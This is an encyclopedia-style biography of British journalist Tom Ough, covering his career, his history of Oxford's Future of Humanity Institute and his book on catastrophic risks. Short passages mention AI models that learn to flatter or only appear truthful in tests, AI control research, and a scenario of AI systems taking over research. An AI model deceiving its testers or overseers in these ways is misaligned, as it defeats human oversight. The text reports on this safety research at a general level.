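# Tom Ough: British journalist and author on existential risk

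## From newspaper features to reporting on catastrophic risk, up to 2024

Tom Ough is a British journalist who writes about threats to human civilisation and the people trying to reduce them. He worked at The Telegraph until 2022 and then freelanced. UnHerd's *Tom Ough* page now lists him as senior editor at the website, which publishes essays and opinion. Most readers know him through *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, his July 2025 book on threats to civilisation, or through Anglofuturism, a podcast he co-hosts about Britain's future.

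An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, told the Financial Times that earthquakes, wars and plagues have all happened before, but "we have never, so far, permanently destroyed the entire future" (Thornhill, *Artificial intelligence*, 2016). Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that the field's dominant approach counts the future value that a disaster would destroy, using utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not hold.

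A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom co-edited a book with that title in 2008. Ough lists asteroid impacts, nuclear war and totalitarianism among its topics in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of his own book. Most of Ough's reporting is about risks in this wider category.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, is a large funder of work on existential risk. Ough treats a 2009 meeting between Toby Ord and Will MacAskill as crucial to its development. MacAskill helped Ord found Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their earnings to charities they consider effective. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna have since committed $8 billion to effective giving, according to the University of St Andrews' *What's bad about being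 good?*.

### Education and newspaper posts

Ough read English language and literature at Oxford, where he was a Casberd scholar, according to the London Futurists podcast. He edited for The Oxford Student and took a master's degree in newspaper journalism at City, University of London. Ahmed (2022), in *The Telegraph news writer Ough departs*, lists the jobs he held next. At The Times he was an online, night and diary reporter (the diary is a column of gossip and short items about public figures). He joined The Telegraph as an editorial trainee, became a writer and commissioning editor on its Weekend section, and rose to senior lifestyle writer. His last post there was news writer for long reads and colour (descriptive reporting from the scene). He left in June 2022, promising on Twitter to share more details "when permitted".

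None of these posts was in science or technology. Ough learned feature writing in them, and his articles for The Spectator give a fair idea of his range. The dates here come from The Spectator Australia's *Tom Ough* page, and the articles' openings from The Spectator's *Tom Ough* page. In July 2021, while still on The Telegraph's staff, he wrote about why the British find bidets funny. He began with a plug-in device that friends had given him as a perverse birthday present, which proved useful when shops ran out of loo paper during the pandemic. In August 2022 he profiled James Preston, a 37-year-old stonemason. That article opens in a churchyard in Wells, among the fragments of a 150-year-old spire that had fallen a few hours earlier.

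He kept his habit of starting with a person or a scene in his work on risk. When a reader asked him in 2025 how to write about effective altruism for a general audience, he recommended stories, for instance about "unusual people whose place in the world is at stake" (Tremlett and Ough, *AMA*, 2025).

### The claim about 2016

The publisher's page for Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) describes him as "one of the first British journalists" to write about the threat of AI, and dates this to 2016. The page doesn't give the article's title, newspaper or argument, so the claim rests on the publisher's word. The date is plausible. Ough wrote for The Telegraph for nearly seven years, so he probably joined around the second half of 2015 and would have been a junior member of staff in 2016.

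The description "one of the first" is harder to support. In March 2014 the technology site The Next Web interviewed Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, in *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all*, and HuffPost UK picked up the interview in *Artificial Intelligence Poses 'Extinction Risk' To Humanity Says Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong*. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and by September he was answering general readers' questions about it in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014).

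The Telegraph, too, had probably run a warning about AI and human survival shortly before Ough joined it. Armstrong told the paper that humans steer the future because they are the smartest species, and that they would hand control to any machine that became smarter. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans* credits those remarks to The Telegraph, and the same words appear in TimesLIVE's *'Machines will take over and destroy us'* (29 June 2015).

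By July 2016, when Thornhill visited Bostrom for the Financial Times, the argument already had well-known supporters and opponents. Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk had compared AI with nuclear weapons. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom, and who did not want to criticise him by name, would not have ranked runaway superintelligence among the ten worst threats. Bostrom argued that learning to control such systems was worthwhile whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80, because nobody would want to reach the brink and find it too late to start. He thought it was too early for governments to regulate. Ough may have been early to the subject for a general feature writer, but British outlets had been reporting the threat for about two years.

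### Consulting and research after The Telegraph

Ough's publisher says that since the pandemic he has concentrated on the greatest threats to humanity, and that after leaving The Telegraph he worked for a philanthropic advice organisation that aims to find and fund the best solutions to the most severe problems. The publisher doesn't name the organisation, but it may have been Effective Giving or Longview. Works in Progress' *Tom Ough* page calls him a consultant for both, as well as for ARIA and the Swift Centre.

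ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds research for the British government that is too speculative for ordinary grant-makers. Effective Giving and Longview both advise wealthy donors, and either would fit the publisher's description; Longview focuses particularly on risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Swift Centre employs panels of forecasters to estimate the probabilities of future events. There is no record of what Ough did for each of them. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Global's page for a podcast interview, he also contributed research to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank on innovation policy, and to Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

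These jobs put Ough partly inside the field he reports on, and his publisher calls him "embedded". This helps him as a journalist because researchers who know him will talk to him. It also gives readers a reason to check how much space he gives to people who doubt that the field's fears are justified. There is no sign that any of these organisations commissioned or influenced his journalism.

### Drilling for heat

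Ough was a contributor to Works in Progress, a magazine about technological and economic progress. Its author page credits him with one article, *Watt lies beneath* (2023), and its newsletter *The power of the earth* introduces him only as the writer of that article, for Issue 13. Neither mentions an editorial post. The author page describes his subjects as "the enhancement of humanity's future or the aversion of its sticky end", and the article mostly concerns the first. It is about geothermal power, which supplied roughly 0.35 per cent of the world's energy in 2020. Ough argues that it could become the largest single source of power if engineers learned to drill deep enough.

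The case starts with the fact that rock gets hotter with depth. Some of the Earth's heat is left over from its formation, and the rest comes from the decay of radioactive elements. One kilometre down, the temperature is about 20 degrees Celsius in most of Britain and nearly 40 in Cornwall, where the granite contains radioactive potassium, thorium and uranium. Soviet scientists drilling the Kola Superdeep Borehole, the deepest hole anyone has dug, expected 100 degrees at 12 kilometres and found 180. At 20 kilometres, the temperature would be around 500 degrees.

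Temperature rises with depth, and above 373°C, water under enough pressure becomes supercritical. It then has the low viscosity of a gas and the high density of a liquid, and holds nearly as much energy by volume as fossil fuels. A power station that could use it would need far fewer wells for the same output.

Conventional equipment cannot drill that deep. At Kola the bits wore out, and replacing them took longer as the hole deepened. The broken rock became hard to clear, and at those temperatures granite behaves more like plastic than stone. The money ran out, and in 1995 workers welded the hole shut. In late 2022 Ough saw the same wear on a smaller scale at the Eden Project, a group of giant greenhouses in Cornwall, where used bits with worn-down tungsten carbide studs stood in a row by the fence.

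Eden's well had other troubles, and Ough gives them nearly as much space as the drilling. Britain had no safety rules for geothermal wells, so the project had to follow those for oil and gas. It paid tens of thousands of pounds a day for equipment to contain an oil or gas blowout, although the well held neither fuel. A pressure test in March 2022 set off a magnitude 1.5 earthquake, which people felt up to three miles away. The scheme, which cost £24 million, now heats the greenhouses with water at 85 degrees, but its managers expected to wait another 13 years for a grid connection to supply electricity.

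Several groups are trying to do better. In "enhanced" geothermal systems, engineers borrow a technique from fracking. They force fluid into hot rock at high pressure to open a network of cracks, then pump water down one well and draw it up hot from a neighbouring one. The US Department of Energy wants to cut the cost of these systems from $450 per megawatt-hour to $45 by 2035. Eavor, a Canadian company, drills sideways to build a closed loop of pipes, like an underground radiator, which loses less heat and makes tremors much less likely.

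The most ambitious method vaporises rock instead of grinding it. Paul Woskov, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had spent years working on nuclear fusion, using a machine called a gyrotron to heat plasma with millimetre waves, which are similar to the waves used in telecommunications but more powerful. In 2008 he aimed the beam at lumps of basalt and granite and found that it could fracture and melt them. Researchers had tried drilling with lasers in the 1990s, but rock dust absorbs laser light. Millimetre waves can pass through the dust, and a pipe can guide them for kilometres. Quaise, a company that grew out of this work in 2018, plans to use the method to drill 20 kilometres down.

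A conventional well eight kilometres deep costs about $50 million in total. Woskov calculated that a gyrotron would need between 916 and 5,750 megawatt-hours of electricity to make a similar one, which would cost between $110,000 and $690,000 at Texan prices. The two costs are not directly comparable, because Woskov's estimate covers only electricity. Ough notes that it leaves out labour and capital, and that Woskov expects both to be much lower than in ordinary drilling, but no one had yet built such a well.

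He also acknowledges what could go wrong. The vaporised rock might condense and fall back down the hole, or the hole might slowly close, because very hot rock gradually deforms rather than snapping as cold rock would. Gyrotrons would have to run day and night, but the record for an 800-kilowatt model was one hour. In March 2023 Quaise made a hole ten metres deep, which was 100 times deeper than Woskov's earliest holes but only a two-thousandth of the depth the company wants. Given these problems, it is surprising that Ough asserts that one of the new methods, though nobody can know which, is bound to make the old drill bits obsolete. His evidence shows only that this is likely. A later MIT article, *Geothermal energy turns red hot*, still described the hottest rock as "far beyond the reach of most conventional drilling rigs".

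Ough's recommendations depend less on that bet. He wants governments to speed up grid connections, write safety rules that suit geothermal wells, settle who owns underground heat, and pay for more research into drilling. The first two follow from what he saw in Cornwall and would help shallower projects even if nobody drilled to 20 kilometres.

### Profiles for Prospect

Ough wrote a series of short profiles for Prospect, a British current affairs magazine. The magazine's *Tom Ough* page lists eleven pieces and describes him as a freelance journalist. Extreme risks are a prominent subject, in pieces such as *How to save humanity from extinction* and *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks*, but he also wrote about lead paint, sustainable architecture and a psychologist's advice on training one's boyfriend.

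The AI profile, *Can we make AI safe?*, dates from just before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where the British government brought together politicians and the heads of AI companies. Its subject is Marius Hobbhahn, the 27-year-old leader of Apollo Research, which works on AI alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Ough explains that developers who try to train a system to tell the truth can easily end up training it to tell people what they want to hear. Apollo therefore studies models in two ways. One is interpretability, which means working out what is happening inside the network. The other is drawing inferences from the model's behaviour without looking inside it, which Hobbhahn compares to psychology.

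Hobbhahn wanted regulation that would change the leading companies' incentives, and feared that the Bletchley summit would produce only handshakes and photographs. Seven years earlier, Bostrom had thought such regulation premature. The governments at the summit signed a declaration on the risks of AI but adopted no binding measures.

The piece is weaker on disagreement. Ough quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us", and the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at between 10 and 25 per cent. He calls this an orthodox view, but the opinions of two company heads are not enough to show that it is. The article includes no sceptic, whereas Thornhill included one in 2016. A short profile has little space for debate, but a newcomer would not learn from this one that researchers disagreed about the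 danger.

In *Could AI make the next pandemic deadlier?* Ough interviews Jaime Yassif, who oversees work on global health security at NTI Bio, an American non-profit. He draws two dangers from a report on AI and biology that she had co-authored. Language models could spread the knowledge needed to assemble dangerous bacteria and viruses, which would let more people attempt it. AI could also plausibly help to design pathogens that have never existed, which would increase the maximum harm an attempt could do. Yassif thinks the next pandemic could be as bad as Covid or "orders of magnitude worse".

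The remedies Yassif favours apply whether or not AI is involved. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could use cheap software to screen their customers and the sequences they order, so that an order for smallpox DNA would raise an alarm before anyone filled it. She also wants a standing, UN-backed procedure for investigating the origin of an outbreak. The reasoning is that a government would take more care if it expected experts to trace a leak or an attack back to it.

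Specialists still disagreed about the size of the danger in 2026. One quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) accepts that there are many barriers to making a biological weapon, but asks how likely it is that none of the many people now working on such things will succeed in the next five years. This specialist is more careful than Ough, acknowledging the difficulty and basing the worry on the number of attempts.

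### Space launch

The last of these freelance pieces, *Britain needs to join the new space race*, published in The Spectator in August 2024, returns to technology. Ough opens with the difficulty of landing the booster of Elon Musk's Starship, the biggest rocket ever built. The booster must come down vertically onto a launchpad if SpaceX is to reuse it quickly, but it slows its fall by firing its engines at the ground, and the heat and force can wreck the pad. Ough had already written for Prospect about an attempt to launch satellites from Cornwall that did not quite succeed. Also in 2024, he published a history of Bostrom's institute, which had closed that April, in the magazine Asterisk.

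## His history of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2024 to 2025

Ough's account of the rise and closure of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the best-documented example of how he works. He published it in Asterisk in November 2024 as *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and extended it the next year as chapter 8 of his book. The staff had already produced their own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which describes what FHI studied, who funded it and where it failed. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed, warned that his report would be neither unbiased nor complete, but readers can check many of Ough's claims against it.

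Ough had known the institute for years. In a footnote to the chapter, he identifies himself as the "breathless young newspaper reporter" who visited in the mid-2010s and likened it to "the School of Athens taking place in an IT support office". He knocked on Toby Ord's door, and Ord talked to him about how our descendants might harness whole galaxies to power their computers. The visit makes his publisher's claim that he was writing about AI by 2016 more credible. Sandberg lists a Telegraph headline, "Wanted: three boffins to save the world from the 'AI apocalypse'", among the press coverage that amused the staff. He gives no author or date, so it is unclear whether Ough wrote the article.

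### From the founding gift to *Superintelligence*

Ough attributes the institute's start to luck. Bostrom was a young Swedish philosopher at Oxford and a transhumanist, someone who hopes to improve human biology and lengthen life radically. He had met James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, and learned through a colleague that Martin was planning to fund research about the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few people for three years. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives the same date and source for the money. Sandberg puts Martin's initial grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of the gift.

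Bostrom hired three researchers, including Sandberg. Bostrom and Sandberg lodged with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, and Bostrom, who had the master bedroom, collected the rent. Staff had temporary contracts and an ugly office, but no teaching duties and, over time, less pressure to publish in journals. Bostrom compared his staff to jewels that needed a special setting. Sandberg remembers the early years as less free, because money was short and researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

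Their main subject at first was the ethics of human enhancement, such as ways of improving people's thinking. By the early 2010s they had largely given it up for AI risk. Ough connects the change with the revival of AI research. Sandberg adds that the enhancement debate had settled into fixed positions, and that its likely effects looked minor compared with those of AI or a global catastrophe. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk (in 2009 according to Sandberg, a little later according to Ough), and its chapter on AI grew until AI became the book's main subject. It came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. In his chapter, Ough raises the awkward possibility that company heads like Altman might have been less aware of superintelligence's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

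Neither version gives a clear idea of how much money followed. According to Sandberg, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, awarded FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

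### The freeze and the closure

In both versions, the decline starts in late 2020, when the university stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring. There was also a freeze on fundraising. FHI's closing statement and Sandberg both attribute the two freezes to the Faculty. Ough is less specific, although most of his evidence concerns the Faculty.

In 2021 the institute moved into a building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022 half the building seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums for work on the long-term future. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that November (both versions say October), and his fraud damaged the reputation of everyone connected with him.

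In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, because he had heard that a critic was about to release it. In the email he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how most readers would hear the claim. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues. They wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough's sources told him that the university would discuss that only with the director.

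Senior staff considered handing management to a chief executive, joining a college, leaving Oxford, or moving to the Faculty of Physics, but none of these plans worked out. In March 2024, a university IT worker interrupted Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, at his desk to tell him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

The scene is good, but it makes the end look more sudden than it was. The Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to both Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement. Ough leaves this decision out of both versions, even though he opens each with that statement. The institute also deposited Sandberg's long report in Oxford's archive on 12 April, four days before the closure, so at least some of the staff had time to prepare (Future of Humanity Institute,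 2024).

### The case against Oxford

Former staff told Ough that bureaucracy had slowly stifled the institute. One FHI administrator invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was how much it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough's chapter quotes this story from Sandberg's report, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

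Sandberg also gives a more serious example, which Ough does not use. Much of FHI's £13.3 million grant remained unspent because the Faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire more researchers and then froze hiring altogether.

Jan Kulveit gave Ough the example with the highest stakes. Kulveit had led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world that could warn of a second. A philanthropic funder offered money for the work, including for software engineers from outside Oxford, but the university found the money too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened. Sandberg confirms that the original project advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day.

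In the chapter Ough goes further and reports the staff's view that such delays led to deaths. He does not estimate how many, or what governments would have done with better forecasts. Kulveit's explanation there is milder than his colleagues' talk of throttling. He thought universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and feared they would be too slow for other risks too.

When Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration, left in June 2022, the headcount had dropped back to its 2017 level. Ough mentions this alongside the hiring freeze, but the freeze was not the only cause. FHI's largest team, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI, had left the university in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions, so its departure still supports the staff's side.

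Ough attributes some of the staff's impatience to Bostrom's 2003 "astronomical waste" argument, which holds that the future could contain an immense amount of happiness, so any delay in reaching it loses some of that happiness for good. Ough writes that anyone who accepts this will see inefficiency as a profound wrong. But Bostrom went on to reason, as Sandberg summarises it, that humanity might destroy itself before reaching that future, and that this loss would be far greater than the loss from delay. Caution therefore matters more than speed. Staff who accepted the whole argument still had reason to resent obstacles to research on existential risk, but not to treat every delay as a disaster.

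Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that Oxford had designed the freezes to hold FHI back. The emails, the unspent grant and the lost COVID project show that the arrangement worked badly, but they do not prove intent. The university told Bostrom that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and Sandberg's remark about the Faculty's limited capacity partly supports this. FHI had grown larger than the Faculty, which may have been unable to cope. But a move to Physics would have relieved the Faculty of the work. Staff suspected that the Faculty had sabotaged this plan. That would have been the strongest evidence of hostility if Ough could have confirmed it, but he reports it only as a suspicion.

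### The case against the institute

Ough takes the opposing case seriously, and nearly all of it comes from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator there in the early 2010s who later helped found a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote on an online forum that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Several staff told Ough that relations worsened when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience shows that there was friction well before that.

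The offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges.

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a more serious complaint when he resigned in August 2021. He had set up the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. In his resignation letter, which he gave to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put too little effort into communicating with staff, and prioritised his own research over the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

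Cotton-Barratt's letter is Ough's best evidence on either side, because he wrote it at the time and addressed it to the man it criticised. Ough does not quote from the letter, so readers have to trust his summary. Sandberg makes that summary easier to trust by conceding that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics", misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

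Ough's own explanation is that the two bodies valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told him that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas at FHI "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference had existed from the start, so it explains the friction better than the timing, though it became harder to ignore once FHI was famous, rich and larger than its host. Ough also notes that the Global Priorities Institute, another young centre that studied large questions, had survived inside the same Faculty. He considers it less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship. Its survival suggests that the Faculty's rules alone would not have ended FHI. In his eulogy at a pub gathering that staff called the institute's wake, Ord said that its death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than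 enough causes.

### Who spoke to him

Timpson declined to comment. Ough sent the university detailed questions, and it replied with the statement it had issued on the closure. The statement begins, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research," and recognises FHI's contribution without giving a reason for ending it. Both the explanation about bandwidth and the university's assurance that the 1996 email had played no part in the decision reached Ough through Bostrom. Ough says only that Oxford has not contradicted him.

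Everyone Ough names as a source on the closure had worked at FHI. The few outsiders are anonymous: a don from another department, who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who attributed the university's attitude to personal grudges. Ough asked the right people and tells readers who refused, so the imbalance is not due to carelessness. The account is good evidence of what it was like to work at FHI and of its faults, which its own staff had little reason to invent, but poor evidence of why the Faculty acted as it did.

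### From article to chapter

The chapter is longer than the article and mostly better. In the article, Ough dated Bostrom's simulation argument, the idea that we may be living in a computer simulation run by our descendants, to a 2001 paper. In the chapter he gives 2003, which matches the list of papers on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. He is also more careful about the story that Bostrom won Martin over when they sat together at a university dinner. He called it "FHI lore" in the article, and in the chapter he adds that Bostrom cannot remember which dinner was which and that Martin has died, so only a second-hand anecdote remains. Twenty-seven pages later, though, he mentions in passing, as fact, that Bostrom had sat next to Martin at dinner.

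Ough also changed his account of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. In the article, he writes that Jan Leike helped create the method after a period at FHI. In the chapter, he credits both Leike and Paul Christiano, in a sentence that seems to imply both had worked there. Sandberg includes Leike in the institute's work on AI safety but does not mention Christiano or the method, so his report cannot confirm the addition.

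The chapter contains some new mistakes. It calls Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, an "early hire", but according to Sandberg he joined in 2011, six years after the founding. Ough also writes that a critic found Bostrom's 1996 email "seventeen years later", but the gap was more than 26 years. These mistakes do not affect the argument, but they are a reason to check his dates.

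The most valuable additions are the views of two critics. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risk, told Ough that one of Bostrom's best-known AI scenarios, in which a single system told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them, looked out of date. Baum saw AI developing into many systems instead, though he allowed that the older idea might come to seem right again, and he credited FHI with serious research. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, was harsher. She thought much of its work was poor and perhaps harmful because it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers. She would look instead at the institutions and incentives that raise the risk of all of them. Ough tests her idea on factory farming, where a few producers take the profits while everyone shares the risk of new diseases. He also reports FHI's usual reply, that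 a small institute could not expect quick results from work on such deep causes.

Ough also learned that in 2019 staff had listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document, and that many had suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. This contradicts the joke, which he repeats in both versions, that FHI foresaw everything except its own end. It also makes the neglect that Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg describe harder to excuse.

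Ough's sympathies are plainer in the chapter. He writes that Bostrom and his team "deservedly" get credit for making existential risk a serious academic subject, and mocks The Guardian for putting Musk in its headline about the closure. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new AI laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy. Ough says we can assume the university designed it to replace FHI, but his only evidence is the similarity of its description.

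The title, *The Misfit Prodigy*, comes from a poem that Bostrom wrote about the institute. Bostrom hosts the whole chapter on his website with Ough's permission, and the Future of Humanity Institute's site links to both versions. The people Ough wrote about evidently think he treated them fairly, even though the chapter includes Cremer's view that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute.

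## The Anti-Catastrophe League, 2025

Mudlark, an imprint of HarperCollins, published Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* on 17 July 2025. The hardback has 336 pages and cost £22, and the paperback followed on 16 July 2026. Ough reads the audiobook, which lasts just under nine and a half hours.

In a question session he and Tremlett held on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, Ough said he had first wanted to call the book *The Doom Busters*, a pun on the 1955 war film *The Dam Busters*. His agent told him to find a title that readers could enjoy without knowing old war films. Ough also said that any echo of Kingsley Amis's novel *The Anti-Death League* was unintended.

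Ough uses "league" figuratively for the scientists, diplomats and entrepreneurs he interviewed, and he explains each danger through one or more people who are working against it. In the introduction, for example, he interviews Andy Weber, an American diplomat who tracked down nuclear weapons material that Russia had lost control of after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the fourteen chapters that follow, Ough nearly always describes a possible remedy along with the threat. But the main source in each chapter is usually someone who already thinks the danger is serious, so doubters appear only if Ough seeks them out.

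### From asteroids to ageing

The first three chapters are about natural risks, including asteroids. In 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect them by crashing a spacecraft into one called Dimorphos, which changed its course. A small push is enough if it comes years before the predicted impact, because the asteroid drifts further from its old path with every orbit.

Supervolcanoes are harder to deal with. A very large eruption could throw up enough ash and sulphur to dim the sun for years. Ough interviewed Anders Sandberg, the former FHI researcher, about interfering with a volcano before it erupts. One approach is to drill carefully into the magma chamber, the store of molten rock beneath the volcano, to make an eruption less likely. In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, his review of the book for The Spectator, Poole (2025) points out the more basic problem that scientists monitor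 only 30 per cent of the world's active volcanoes for signs of an eruption.

In their chapter summary, Tremlett and Ough label only solar storms as disputed, although specialists also disagree about several of the other dangers, including AI. The sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged particles, and a big enough one could bring down power grids across half the Earth. John Kappenman, whom Ough calls "a doubted prophet of doom", thinks civilisation would find it very difficult to recover. A storm drives extra current through long power lines, and if that current destroyed many of the large transformers that grids rely on, replacing them could take years. If the grid shut itself down before they burned out, engineers could restart it much sooner.

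The chapter on nuclear weapons includes two near misses. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, guessed correctly that an apparent American missile attack was a computer fault, and Vasili Arkhipov vetoed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Ough also interviewed Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the last nuclear arms treaty with Russia.

In the next chapter he asks how people would eat if prevention failed. David Denkenberger runs ALLFED, an organisation that plans for feeding the world after a disaster. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, but people could grow fungi for food on a huge scale, because fungi don't need sunlight and live on dead plants, which would be plentiful. The plan would work equally well after an asteroid strike or a supervolcano. Ough discusses the logistics and the strain of thinking about mass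 starvation for a living.

On climate and energy, Ough complains that governments have neglected nuclear power, and he expands his earlier article on geothermal drilling into a chapter. The most contentious remedy is solar geoengineering, which he covers through Andrew Song, a "renegade" in the field. Sulphur particles released high in the atmosphere would reflect some sunlight and cool the planet, but they would not remove carbon dioxide, so the warming would return if the releases stopped. When a forum reader asked who should govern this, Ough said that a project affecting everyone seemed to demand accountability, but he doubted that everyone on Earth would ever get a vote on it.

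Ough opens the first pandemic chapter by imagining an engineered pathogen leaking from a laboratory. One of his defences is far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills microbes in the air. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet harms skin and eyes, but far-UVC barely penetrates either, so lamps could run while people are in the room. An early blurb for the book mentions a physicist who invented a germ-killing light after a friend's death. The second pandemic chapter covers the history of bioweapons programmes and the diplomacy meant to prevent outbreaks.

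The last full chapter, on ageing, fits the book least well. Ageing kills nearly everyone who escapes other causes of death, but it does not threaten civilisation, because new generations replace the old. Ough interviews longevity researchers and takes the chapter's title, "The Methuselarity", from a term for the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. One reader complained on Goodreads that the chapter ignores the years of life that poorer countries could gain from decent health care and malaria treatment. The complaint is fair, and those gains need no new science.

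### The AI chapters

Chapters 11 to 13 are about AI. In chapter 11, Ough follows work on AI alignment from its beginnings, which FHI influenced, to more recent methods. He interviews Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda about mechanistic interpretability, a detailed form of the interpretability research he had described in Prospect.

Developers make a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it gives good answers, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Nobody can tell from the numbers how the model reaches those answers. Interpretability researchers try to find out by recording the activity inside the network while it processes a large amount of text, and looking for a pattern that occurs whenever a particular subject comes up. Then they strengthen or suppress that pattern. If the answers change as they predicted, the pattern is probably part of how the model handles the subject.

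This could help with alignment because a truthful model and one that has only learned to look truthful in tests may give identical answers. Someone who understood the models' internal activity might be able to tell them apart, which testers who see only the answers cannot do. But researchers who have identified some of the patterns in that activity still do not know what the rest do, so they cannot rule out a pattern that makes a model only look truthful.

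Ough then turns to Buck Shlegeris, who left interpretability to work on AI control. The chapter therefore includes real disagreement between specialists, which Ough's 2023 profile of Marius Hobbhahn did not. These specialists all take the danger seriously but disagree about how to deal with it.

Chapter 12, on AI governance, is called "Poking the Shoggoth". A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and AI researchers jokingly use it to represent what lies behind a chatbot's polite manner. Ough relies on insiders at 10 Downing Street and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute originated in a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has tested models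 since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results in areas that matter for national security and public safety.

Insiders are a good source for how officials made their decisions, since little of that reaches the public, but they are less reliable on whether the institute works because they helped to build it. Ough counts it among the British government's recent successes and suggests that such bodies succeed because they sit outside the normal bureaucracy. The published results confirm that the institute does a lot of testing, but it is harder to establish whether the tests have made companies change or hold back a model. In May 2026 The Star reported that governments had largely not set up the kind of safety review for AI that they have for medicines and cars. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told the paper that the speed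 of the technology compared with that of governments kept her awake at night.

Whistleblowing, the subject of chapter 13, matters more when outside checks are this limited, because employees may be the only people who know what a company has found. Ough interviews Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, at the risk of losing valuable shares. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, and his time at OpenAI makes him a useful witness to how the company behaved. Neither fact helps much in judging his forecast, which depends on how quickly automated research would speed up progress.

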